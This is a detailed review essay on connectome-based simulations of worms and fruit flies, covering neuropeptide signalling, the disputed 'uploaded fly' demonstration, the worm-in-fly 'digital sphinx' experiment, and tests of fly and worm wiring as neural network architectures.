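In one test, they applied a travelling wave of force to the simulated body, worked backwards to the corresponding muscle and neuron activity, then ran the nervous system forwards from there and observed how the body moved. The wave of force alone produced postures that were about 20% off, whatever its rhythm. With the nervous system included and a wave lasting about two seconds, the error fell to 4.6% for forward crawling and 3.6% for backward crawling, which is within the range for living worms. Since nobody had tuned the network to that rhythm, the better match there probably comes from the wiring and the rough physical constants. However, the network didn't start the wave itself in this test.

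In other tests the model did produce its own rhythms, as when a constant current into the touch neurons near the tail made the motor neurons oscillate. Stimulating neurons known to control forward and backward crawling moved the simulated body in the expected direction. The model also reproduced the results of some experiments in which biologists had destroyed neurons involved in the response to touch. These matches are mostly qualitative, and the new circuits that Kim and colleagues propose based on removing simulated neurons still need to be tested in worms.

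*A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only about 15 neurons closely involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and treats more than 100 of the neurons that connect to them as outside input. With parameters constrained by whole-brain recordings, the model switches between forward crawling and reversals at seemingly random times, as worms do. In the later version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the core neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement when they receive no input.

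A model called CANN shows that fitting can leave many possible sets of parameters. Its *Supplementary Data Legend* lists 267 cells and the ten most promising sets. The team chose these ten because they reproduced the effects of destroying certain head neurons and of a particular mutation. That was a sensible way to choose, but the same experiments can no longer be used to test the model.

Researchers can also ignore the wiring and model the worm's neural activity from recordings alone. Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of activity from the previous ones. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, these networks can predict about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting roughly 0.7 seconds. If the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take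 recordings from around 8,400 worms, which would be a large but not unreasonable project.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

All of these models need a record of what happens in a real worm when one neuron becomes active. Randi and colleagues published one in 2023, the signal-propagation atlas. Their connectome simulation predicted the responses poorly, but the raw measurements, which don't depend on any assumptions about how neurons work, also disagree with the wiring.

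The researchers activated another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, and recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head. Of the pairs they measured, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and the chance fell with each extra step between them. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and responding pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart.

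A synapse that produced no response in the experiment may work only when the worm is hungry or when another input arrives at the same time. Responses also varied from trial to trial, and some switched between excitation and inhibition. The genetic changes needed for the experiment slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 millimetres per second before the team immobilised them, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Randi and colleagues therefore describe their count of working connections as a lower bound.

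The atlas was still better than anatomy at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms, which were recorded separately. Synapse counts predicted these patterns poorly, the connectome simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best. Its predictions improved markedly when the team drove only six particular neurons in the simulation, so a few cells may have a large influence on the worm's spontaneous activity.

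### Signalling outside synapses

Some of the unexpected responses came from neuropeptides, which can drift to any nearby cell with a matching receptor. Neurons release them, along with some other transmitters, from containers called dense-core vesicles.

The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The connectome simulation predicted that three types of sensory neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) would not respond to RID, but in real worms all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release dense-core vesicles properly, the responses shrank or disappeared. All three types carry receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single-contact synapses, each found in only one of four individual connectomes, so the wiring is unlikely to explain the responses.

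Randi and colleagues then found 53 other pairs that responded in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants. These pairs responded about as quickly as the rest of the atlas, some in less than a second, although biologists usually think of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust a circuit over minutes or hours. Peptides can also reverse the expected effect of a synapse. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but excites it overall because it also releases a peptide.

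As of late 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides. It's less clear how much this omission would matter in a larger animal. These molecules can drift across a worm's head quickly because it is tiny, but Randi and colleagues note that the greater distances in a mammal's brain might make such signals slower or weaker.

### Narrowing the gap between wiring and activity

The atlas made the connectome look almost useless for predicting activity, but later work shows that this was too pessimistic. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*, had already found that a model restricted to real connections predicted unseen neurons better than an unrestricted one. The most important reply came from the laboratory that made the atlas. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*,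 Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues fitted a very simple model to the atlas recordings. At each time step,

new activity = **A** × current activity + stimulation + noise.

**A** is a table of each neuron's direct effect on every other. Its values were fitted freely where the connectome has a synapse and fixed at zero everywhere else. Neurons without a direct connection can still affect each other over several steps. For example, if neuron X affects Y with strength 0.5 and Y affects Z with strength 0.4, a pulse of 1 in X becomes 0.2 in Z two steps later.

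The team tested the model on worms they had left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated with neurons' measured responses 92% as strongly as repeated measurements correlated with each other. If repeated measurements had a correlation of 0.50, for example, the model's would be 0.46. The model did much worse when its connections were shuffled but their number stayed the same. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve it.

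Both studies fitted connection strengths to real wiring, but one found poor agreement and the other found good agreement. Differences in scoring probably explain part of this. Randi and colleagues scored their predictions against a perfect match, so random variation in the measurements lowered the score, whereas the later study allowed for that variation. Randi and colleagues also kept standard assumptions about how quickly the neurons respond, while the newer model could learn its dynamics from the recordings.

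Neuropeptides may still be important despite the newer result, because a model that lacks a peptide signal can partly imitate it by strengthening a wired route between the same two neurons. Such a route will often exist, since responding cells are an average of two steps apart. Creamer told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that peptide signalling may account for a small share of the total and still be very important for particular connections. One useful test would be to remove only the supposed peptide effects from a model fitted to normal worms and see whether it predicts the mutants.

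The same laboratory also found that the overall layout of the wiring is a poor guide to neural activity. Groups of closely connected neurons mostly don't match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, and the neurons with the most synaptic partners are mostly not the ones with the most working connections. So the wiring limits what the worm's neurons can do, but it's hard to predict their activity from the wiring without fitting a model to recordings. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

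### Can a fitted model explain anything?

Critics of fitted models argue that they reproduce behaviour without explaining it. With enough adjustable numbers, a network can produce crawling for reasons that have nothing to do with the worm. *explanatory power of c elegans neural models*, a forum post, rates explanations of movement based on simulated voltages as weak and highly uncertain as long as it is unknown which connections excite and which inhibit. *The digital sphinx* offers the most vivid support for the objection by showing that a network with worm wiring could make a fly's body walk.

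Worm-like crawling doesn't show that a model's neurons are accurate. OpenWorm's identical neurons, BAAIWorm's fitted neurons and modWorm's unfitted neurons all move a simulated body in a worm-like way, but they can't all be accurate descriptions of the same cells. The Hiroshima worm also backed away when poked, though its connection strengths were set by an algorithm rather than measured.

Fitting a model to good recordings is usually better than guessing. The fitted model should then predict experiments that weren't used in the fit, and a network with scrambled wiring shouldn't be able to do the same after equal fitting. Creamer's model does well on both tests, so it is evidence that the worm's connections shape its activity. BAAIWorm's crawling and its response to damage don't meet this standard, although electrode recordings give some support to its models of individual neurons.

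A model can predict a system's behavior well without explaining it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, told The Transmitter that only Creamer's model "knows" where the causes lie. The model contains a fitted number for every connection, and a person reading those numbers wouldn't learn why the worm turns around. Buelow suggests testing the model on a part of the nervous system that biologists already understand, such as the sensory circuits. The premotor model is easier to interpret because it has only about 15 core neurons, and its developers used it to separate the roles of gap junctions and chemical synapses.

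### What the worm models have given AI

The worm models have taught biologists that the nervous system seems to favour a particular crawling rhythm, that signals commonly pass through several neurons, and that the movement circuit is biased towards going forwards. The stimulation experiment, not a simulation, revealed that peptides can act in under a second, though the failed predictions helped to show where to look.

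None of this work has clearly led to a new AI method. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review about turning worm circuits into AI, comes closest to claiming that it could. It suggests that a simulation combining brain, body and environment "can serve as a reference" for designing small, robust networks, for example in robot navigation. This is a hope about future use, and BAAIWorm is an odd template for a small network. It has few neurons, but each has many compartments and several kinds of ion channel, so it takes far more computing than an artificial network with the same number of units.

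The review draws from BAAIWorm the general principle of combining a compact circuit with constant feedback from the environment. Engineers used feedback control long before anyone had a worm connectome. *OpenWorm*, the project's 2018 overview, even borrows the idea from AI research. It cites AI researchers' view that feedback between sensing and movement could help AI systems learn from less data as one more reason to simulate the worm's body.

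Peptide signalling loosely resembles attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers. A neuron releases peptides that act only on cells with the right receptor, so which cells receive the signal depends on a chemical match rather than a fixed wire. In attention, each item takes information from the items that best match its query. But attention was already standard in AI when biologists published the worm's peptide map in 2023, so peptide signalling is at most another example of an idea that engineers already had.

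As with the fly vision model, methods have mostly passed from AI to biology. BAAIWorm's connection strengths came from numerical optimisation, and Simeon and colleagues used standard sequence-prediction networks. OpenWorm is testing whether customised language models can help check its simulations, and its roadmap proposes using AI models of proteins to estimate how ion channels behave. Liquid neural networks, the AI method best known for its link to the worm, predate both BAAIWorm and modWorm, so they cannot have come from either.

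## Connecting brain models to simulated bodies

Walking is weak evidence about the neurons in a fly model, just as crawling is in a worm model. Engineers can make a simulated fly walk, fly and find food without simulating any of its neurons. If such a body is connected to a brain model, watching it move doesn't show how much the brain model contributes. This caused a good deal of confusion in March 2026, when a company announced that it had uploaded a fly.

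### Simulated bodies and their controllers

Researchers have built two detailed simulated fly bodies that anyone can download. Both run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how a body moves when forces act on its joints. Each body needs a controller, a program that sets how each joint should move. Neither team derived its walking controller from a connectome.

In *NeuroMechFly v2*, Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the first of these bodies walk. They filmed a real fly walking down a corridor, extracted one step for each pair of legs, and had the simulated legs repeat those steps. Six linked oscillators, one per leg, coordinate the timing of the steps, and a few rules adjust a leg that gets stuck. Whatever steers the fly has to supply only two numbers, one for speed and one for turning. If those numbers were random, the fly would probably wander,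 but its legs would still step like a real fly's.

Wang-Chen and colleagues used simple arithmetic to steer the fly by smell. Their program compared the smell's strength on the two sides of the head and turned the fly towards the stronger side, or away from it if the smell was unpleasant. In a harder test, a conventional neural network guided the fly over rough ground and around an obstacle to the source of a smell. Neither test used fly wiring, but a third used one of Lappalainen and colleagues' trained vision networks, whose activity let the simulated fly detect and follow another fly.

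The other body can fly as well as walk. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, gave it 67 parts and 102 degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can move. Its walking controller is an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. The controller was rewarded for matching about 13,000 recorded snippets of real flies walking, 64 minutes in total.

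After roughly a billion simulation steps, the simulated fly walked much like a real one, with an average of 3.9 feet on the ground at 1 centimetre per second and 3.1 at 4 centimetres per second, close to the figures for real flies. A second network learned to fly from 43 seconds of recordings and followed new flight paths with a median error of a quarter of a millimetre. Vaxenburg and colleagues say these networks do a job like that of the fly's nerve cord but are not models of it.

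### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, and Philip Shiu is its head of engineering. In early March 2026, one of its founders posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, followed on 8 March with the announcement *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), in which he credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which they tested without a body, so it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

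Two days later the company published a much more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined three published models: Shiu and colleagues' untrained brain, Lappalainen and colleagues' trained visual system, and the NeuroMechFly body. They exchange information every 15 milliseconds in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world switch on matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
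2. The brain model runs for 15 ms.
3. A program reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and turns it into commands, such as "walk faster" or "turn left".
4. The body's controllers carry out the commands for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses.

| Action in the video | Sensory neurons switched on | Output neurons read |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Taste | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forwards | Taste | oDN1 |
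| Cleaning the antennae | Touch neurons in the antennae | aDN1 |
| Eating | Taste | MN9 |

Apart from MN9, these outputs are among the roughly 1,300 descending neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Descending neurons usually work in groups, so a handful can carry only a small part of the brain's signals to the body. Modelers also have to decide how sharply the body should turn for a given amount of firing in DNa02. Eon Systems acknowledges that its team chose such values by hand and somewhat arbitrarily.

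The 15 ms exchange is a compromise too. A walking fly takes about 70 to 140 ms per step, so the brain model can update its commands several times per step. But a neuron firing at 100 Hz produces an average of only 1.5 spikes in 15 ms, so a command based on one exchange would fluctuate unless the program smoothed it. Flight would be harder still, since a fly beats its wings about three times in 15 ms. Eon says the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

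Accounts of the walking controller differ. Eon describes it as a slightly modified NeuroMechFly controller trained to imitate walking, whereas the published NeuroMechFly controller replays recorded steps with oscillators and rules. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, which Eon's own account doesn't mention. Eon didn't release its code with the video, so outsiders couldn't check these accounts. In every account, the controller produces the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help produce them, but Eon's model has none of these neurons.

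The visual system contributed even less. Its activity fed into the brain model, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the video shows this same activity lighting up beside the fly. A viewer would naturally assume that these neurons were moving the legs.

Eon also says that the virtual fly has no hunger or learning, because the brain model lacks them, and that it performs only a few behaviours. A looming object activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the team hadn't yet connected them to an escape movement. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting a path, but an emulation would also have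 to simulate how the neurons' signals produce movement.

### Was it an upload?

The best criticism of the video is that a much simpler program could have produced it. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests a script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forwards. Carboncopies Foundation adds that the controller turns even noisy commands into neat steps, and that the virtual world may offer only one sensible action at a time. Both objections seem right. They don't show that the brain model was useless, but the evidence for it comes from Shiu and colleagues' experiments on living flies, and the video adds very little.

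Eon could have made the demonstration more informative by running the same body with shuffled connection weights. If the shuffled brain also reached the banana and ate it, the fly's wiring wouldn't explain the behaviour. Offering sugar mixed with something bitter would help too, because the fly would have to weigh two signals and the script would need another rule. Carboncopies instead suggests checking whether neurons in the model, such as those that act as the fly's internal compass, behave as they do in a living fly.

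Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploads come in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that Shiu and colleagues' brain model would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it. I think this is correct. The brain model may well be a partial emulation of feeding and grooming, but attaching a body that can already walk doesn't make the emulation more complete.

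Some of Eon's people doubted that "upload" was the right word. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advises the company, said it had ignored advice not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Even "digital twin" may overstate the result, since the review *Connectomes* describes this kind of simulation as a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics, and not of the living brain.

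Eon's supporters have a better argument than the one about levels. A crude model built from a connectome responded sensibly, when it might have produced nothing like fly behaviour. This is weak evidence that emulation needs less biological detail than many people expected, but it also comes from the 2024 brain model.

The critics give Eon credit for useful engineering, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that nobody would have objected if the company had called its demonstration the first closed loop between a connectome-based brain model and a body. That claim would still have needed qualifying, since Wang-Chen and colleagues had closed such a loop with the visual system in 2024, and BAAIWorm had done it for a worm. The engineering doesn't seem to depend on anything secret. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a partial reproduction of the demonstration, built from public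 components in about three days, though that fly moved with a sort of hop and shuffle.

### A worm's network in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking can reveal little about a brain model. In *The digital sphinx*, they made a simulated fly's body walk using the nervous system of a worm, *C. elegans*.

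The team set the strengths and signs of the worm's connections from synapse counts and transmitters, as earlier modellers had, and kept them fixed. The body was Vaxenburg and colleagues' fly, whose 148 sensors measured the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. They connected these sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a neuron that detects smells in a worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. Signals then spread through the worm's wiring to its 140 motor neurons.

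The only trained part was the readout, an artificial network that turned the motor neurons' activity into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted it until the simulated fly walked much like a real one, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs.

This is close to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network mixes its inputs in many ways and a trained readout picks out what it needs. An invented example shows why the wiring may hardly matter. Suppose the leg sensors produce two signals, *s* and *c*, that rise and fall with each step but peak at different times, and that one leg joint needs *c*. In one network, two neurons carry

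*s* + *c* and *s* − *c*,

so the readout subtracts the second from the first and halves the result. In a network with different wiring, they carry

2*s* + *c* and *s* + 3*c*.

Now the readout doubles the second, subtracts the first and divides by five. It recovers *c* in both cases, so the leg moves the same way. A readout that draws on 140 neurons can be adjusted in far more ways than this one.

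The experiment's method differs from Eon's. Eon's team described choosing a few output neurons and setting their effects by hand, while the sphinx has a large trained readout connected to all the worm's motor neurons. But the experiment does show that a body's realistic movement doesn't prove its brain model is accurate. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on both the trained model of fly vision and the Vaxenburg body, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly using Eon's method might walk too.

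### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* on 17 August 2026 with three public reviews. The editors judged the evidence for the paper's basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. The journal marked this version as unrevised, and its page for the paper listed no later version in early September.

The main objection is that Brunton and colleagues didn't test the obvious control, a randomly connected network, which they say would have done the job equally well. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* suggested trying a random network, a shuffled worm connectome and some other simple system that changes over time. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* shows that such comparisons are feasible.

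The control is especially important here because worms crawl rhythmically. Two reviewers pointed out that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, which the readout then learned to convert into steps. If so, the worm's wiring would have helped, and the experiment wouldn't be as meaningless as the paper says. The paper partly answers this objection by attributing the neurons' rhythmic activity to the leg sensors, which drove the network in time with the fly's steps, so the rhythm need not have come from the worm.

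The paper's warning about brain models holds either way, because the fly walked convincingly with a worm's nervous system, which does not emulate a fly's even if it provides a convenient rhythm. The missing control experiment matters more for the claim that the exercise teaches us nothing about either animal.

One reviewer also doubted, fairly, that the trick would work so easily for behaviours without a steady rhythm, such as finding a route by sight. The same reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised that the model was bad without being told that its neurons came from a worm. Silencing tests like those Shiu and colleagues ran seem the best way. The sphinx would fail them at once because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

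### Finding a walking rhythm without a body

Brunton and Tuthill's groups had already used a connectome simulation more informatively. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, which suggests that the spinal cord or nerve cord contains a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Nobody had identified such a circuit for walking in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues looked for one in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025) by simulating 4,604 neurons involved in controlling a fly's front legs. The simulation included 144 leg motor neurons but no body.

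The firing rate *r* of each neuron follows

τ × d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + max(0, *r*max × tanh(*a* × (input − θ) / *r*max)).

Each neuron's input is any outside stimulation plus the firing rates of connected neurons, weighted by synapse counts and signs. A neuron starts to fire when its input exceeds the threshold θ. Its rate then rises with a steepness set by *a*, levels off at *r*max, and responds at a speed set by τ. Nobody has measured these four values for most of the neurons, so the team drew all 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges and repeated the simulation many times. They didn't train the network or tune it to walk.

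They then gave a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn. Only 37 produced a clear rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which biologists already knew could make even a headless fly walk.

To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, restoring any whose loss stopped it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts they ended up with the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). These produce a rhythm as follows:

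1. DNg100 excites E1 through 187 synapses.
2. E1 strongly excites E2, through 539 synapses.
3. E2 excites I1, which takes a moment to respond.
4. I1 inhibits E1 and E2, and they fall quiet.
5. Without their input I1 falls quiet too, and E1 starts again.

The simulated rhythm roughly matched the 7 to 15 steps per second of a walking fly, but the match is less impressive because the frequency depends on the assumed values of τ. A more significant result is that a map of another fly's nerve cord also gave a small circuit containing E1 and E2, though with a different inhibitory neuron. The rhythm also survived random errors of up to about 10% in the connection strengths, similar to the uncertainty in the synapse counts.

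The team tested two predictions in headless flies. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the legs step faster, as it had in the simulation. In the second test, activating a group of neurons called DNb08 made the legs wave rhythmically, like those of an insect searching for a foothold. The experiments used only seven and ten flies, but the DNb08 result is impressive because the simulation had picked out those neurons before anyone had studied their function.

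The circuit doesn't fully explain walking. The simulated left and right legs didn't keep time with each other, and some muscles that a walking fly probably uses received no rhythmic signal. Pugliese and colleagues also hadn't yet silenced E1 or E2 in a fly, which would be the most direct test of their proposal.

Another team has since provided partial support. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* presents evidence from living flies that each leg has its own rhythm generator. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), the team traced connections from neurons known to affect walking and proposed a circuit of five neurons, one of which is also in the three-neuron circuit. They also found neurons that inhibit the circuit on the opposite side, which could explain how the legs alternate.

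### What behaviour can say about spillover

The fly in Eon's video got its walking skill from NeuroMechFly's controllers. Vaxenburg and colleagues' fly learned to walk through reinforcement learning, which AI developers already had, and the sphinx got its skill the same way. A viewer of Eon's video could easily, but wrongly, think that AI developers now have access to whatever makes a fly competent.

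The three-neuron circuit, which came from simulating a connectome, is a better candidate for use in AI. An engineer can build it without knowing anything about flies by connecting two units that excite each other to a slower one that inhibits both, then supplying a steady input. But AI researchers could have found it without studying the fly. Pugliese and colleagues note that early neural network theory already covered similar minimal circuits, and that three units are the fewest that will work if no unit can excite itself. Engineers have also used rhythm generators in robots for years. The discovery is much more useful to biologists than to roboticists because it shows which cells the fly may use.

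The people who build simulated bodies hope to help AI. *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*, from EPFL, the Swiss university where NeuroMechFly was developed, suggests that such work could lead to more autonomous and robust AI systems. So far the clearest contribution is to software, as with TensorStore. Vaxenburg and colleagues needed ways to simulate sticky feet and the air around a beating wing, and both are now general features of MuJoCo that other researchers can use for other bodies.

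A body can still be a good test of a brain model, especially when the model fails. *The cyborg fly* finds that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but that coordination requires substitutes for something the model lacks. Success would be evidence of spillover if the body did something that neither its controller nor its training could explain. For example, a virtual fly might learn to avoid a new smell after one bad experience, while rewired networks with the same body and training could not. AI developers would then have good reason to find out how.

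## Fly and worm wiring used as neural network architecture

The most direct way to test whether this research can help AI is to build a machine learning system with an animal's wiring and see whether it performs better than the same system wired differently. If it does, AI developers can benefit from the wiring without understanding why it works better.

Researchers who build neural networks from fly or worm wiring differ in how much they train. In reservoir computing, they freeze the whole connectome and train only the readout. Other teams keep which neurons connect and train most of the rest, sometimes including the strength of every connection. A few use one small circuit, such as the one a worm uses to move, as the starting structure of an otherwise ordinary network. More training usually gives better results but makes it harder to tell how much the animal's wiring contributed.

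### A walking controller built on the fly's brain map

A 2025 workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, introduced flyGNN, a network with FlyWire's wiring that made a simulated fly walk and turn. Its 2026 successor, FlyGM, is one of the best tests of fly wiring so far because *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* compares its wiring with several other kinds.

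FlyGM has one unit for each neuron in the map, and each unit holds 32 numbers instead of a single voltage. At every time step:

1. A small trained network compresses 1,253 measurements from the body and eyes into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons.
2. Each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and sign.
3. A second trained network, shared by all the neurons, turns this sum into the neuron's new state. It also uses a few trained numbers specific to that neuron.
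4. After four rounds of this, a trained decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the joints and sticky feet.

The connection strengths stay fixed. FlyGM first learned to imitate the ordinary neural network that came with Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly, then improved through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error in the direction the body faced, in degrees.

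| Wiring | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 radians/s | Turning at 7 radians/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, same degrees, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

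On the sharpest turn, the full fly network's error is 5.26 degrees lower than the rewired network's. This difference combines the effect of the fly wiring with that of synapse counts and signs, which the rewired network lacked. The second row can be used to separate the two effects. With all connections equal, changing from rewired to fly wiring lowers the error from 13.55 to 11.00 degrees, a reduction of 2.55. Adding the counts and signs lowers it by another 2.71. Which neurons connect to which therefore accounts for about 48% of the advantage on this turn, and for at least 83% in the three easier conditions.

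The team didn't test distributing the fly's counts and signs across the rewired connections, so any wiring given those counts and signs may be able to produce some of the 2.71-degree difference. The signs are also partly wrong. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, although it is usually inhibitory in the fly brain, and making glutamate excitatory in Shiu and colleagues' model made its feeding predictions much worse. FlyGM still steers well, so its success probably doesn't depend on its neurons behaving like the fly's.

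The ordinary network is a weaker baseline than it looks. It also compresses its 1,253 inputs into 32 numbers at the start, and unlike FlyGM it keeps no information from one moment to the next. An ordinary network can control this body well, since FlyGM's teacher was one.

The fly wiring's advantage over the rewired network is harder to attribute to chance, because it is much larger than the variation between runs. The fly brain's division into regions may explain it. Over half of the brain's neurons belong to the visual system and connect mostly with one another. Rewiring spreads their connections across the brain, which may drown out the signals needed for walking. If so, an engineer could get the same benefit by dividing any network into modules. Researchers could test this by shuffling the connections while keeping the same number within each region and between each pair of regions.

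Dhiman found no such advantage in fair comparisons on the fly motion-vision network, but those comparisons stopped after ten training steps and would have missed any advantage that appears later.

### Finding a goal when the cameras fail

In *FLYNN*, Wang and Chen (2026) used FlyWire's wiring to steer a simulated robot around obstacles. Here, training also adjusted the connection strengths. They report that the network navigated about as well as conventional networks of similar size and coped much better with unfamiliar surroundings. It also kept working without vision, while the conventional networks largely failed.

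In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) retrained FLYNN and added a laser rangefinder, whose readings enter the network through 37 neurons that sense vibration in the bristles on a fly's head. The robot has 12 seconds to reach a goal in a 14-metre square arena with 20 obstacles. With its cameras off, it still receives the goal's direction and a signal when it touches something. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi compared the fly network with two compact image-recognition networks and a small-world network, in which most connections are local and a few are random shortcuts. All four networks had the rangefinder.

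| Network | Trained parameters | Success with full vision | Success with cameras off | Success with unfamiliar textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 4.08 million | 96.6% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Small-world | 5.76 million | 88.8% | 53.0% | 7.4% |
| MobileNet | 3.99 million | 86.6% | 56.6% | 0% |
| EfficientNet | 5.29 million | 85.2% | 44.6% | 0% |

These are good scores, but Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once, and results seem to vary a lot between training runs. When they retrained the original FLYNN without the rangefinder, it succeeded 53.4% of the time without vision, compared with about 44.3% in the original study, and 29.2% with unfamiliar textures, compared with 42.1%. Differences in training and testing may explain part of the gaps, but they are about as large as many of the fly network's leads.

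The networks also had odd weaknesses. With the rangefinder on, the fly network did 18 points worse with its left eye off than with its right eye off, while MobileNet did 23 points better with the left eye off. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi could not explain either result. The conventional networks did not fail completely without vision. MobileNet still reached the goal 41.2% of the time with both vision and the rangefinder off.

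The small-world network is also a loose control, because its neurons all have similar numbers of connections, whereas a fly brain has a few very well-connected neurons and many poorly connected ones. Still, the 51-point lead on unfamiliar textures is too large to ignore. The test is worth repeating with several training runs and a rewired network that preserves each neuron's number of connections.

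### Fixed connectomes as reservoirs

With a reservoir, training can't blur the comparison between wirings in this way, because the connections never change. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, made a reservoir from 297 worm neurons. The activity *x* of each neuron follows

new *x* = (1 − α) × *x* + α × tanh(input from other neurons + outside input + bias).

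Here α sets how quickly the neuron responds. Synapse counts and predicted signs determine the input from other neurons, although 1,864 of the 3,604 connections had no clear predicted sign and received one at random.

One of Churchland and colleagues' tests measured memory. For each delay from 1 to 30 steps, the readout estimated what the input had been that many steps earlier. The squared correlation between the estimate and the true input gives a score from 0 to 1, and the sum over all delays is the network's memory capacity. They also measured how well the reservoir computed nonlinear functions of past inputs, and how distinctly it responded to different inputs. They repeated each test with 96 combinations of settings.

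On all three measures, the worm's network scored lower on average than versions with rewired connections, shuffled weights or both. But its scores varied less across combinations of settings, which could save an engineer some tuning.

But the steadiness may not come from the wiring itself. Before running a reservoir, researchers usually multiply all its weights by one number to bring its spectral radius close to 1. The spectral radius is the size of the weight matrix's largest eigenvalue, a rough measure of how strongly activity feeds back on itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose the worm's network has a spectral radius of 40 and a shuffled version has one of 20. Dividing the worm's weights by 40 and the shuffled ones by 20 brings both to 1, but leaves the shuffled network with connections twice as strong. Stronger connections may improve memory while making the network more sensitive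 to its settings. Churchland and colleagues found this pattern throughout their experiments, though they could not separate the effect of the wiring from that of the rescaling.

Whether the worm's wiring helped also depended on the connection weights. Shuffling the wiring lowered performance instead of raising it when every connection had a strength of +1 or −1, and made little difference when every connection was +1. The share of inhibitory connections mattered more than any of these differences. About 24% of the worm's connections are inhibitory, and networks closer to 50% performed better but less steadily. An engineer can set that share in a random network without using any data from worms.

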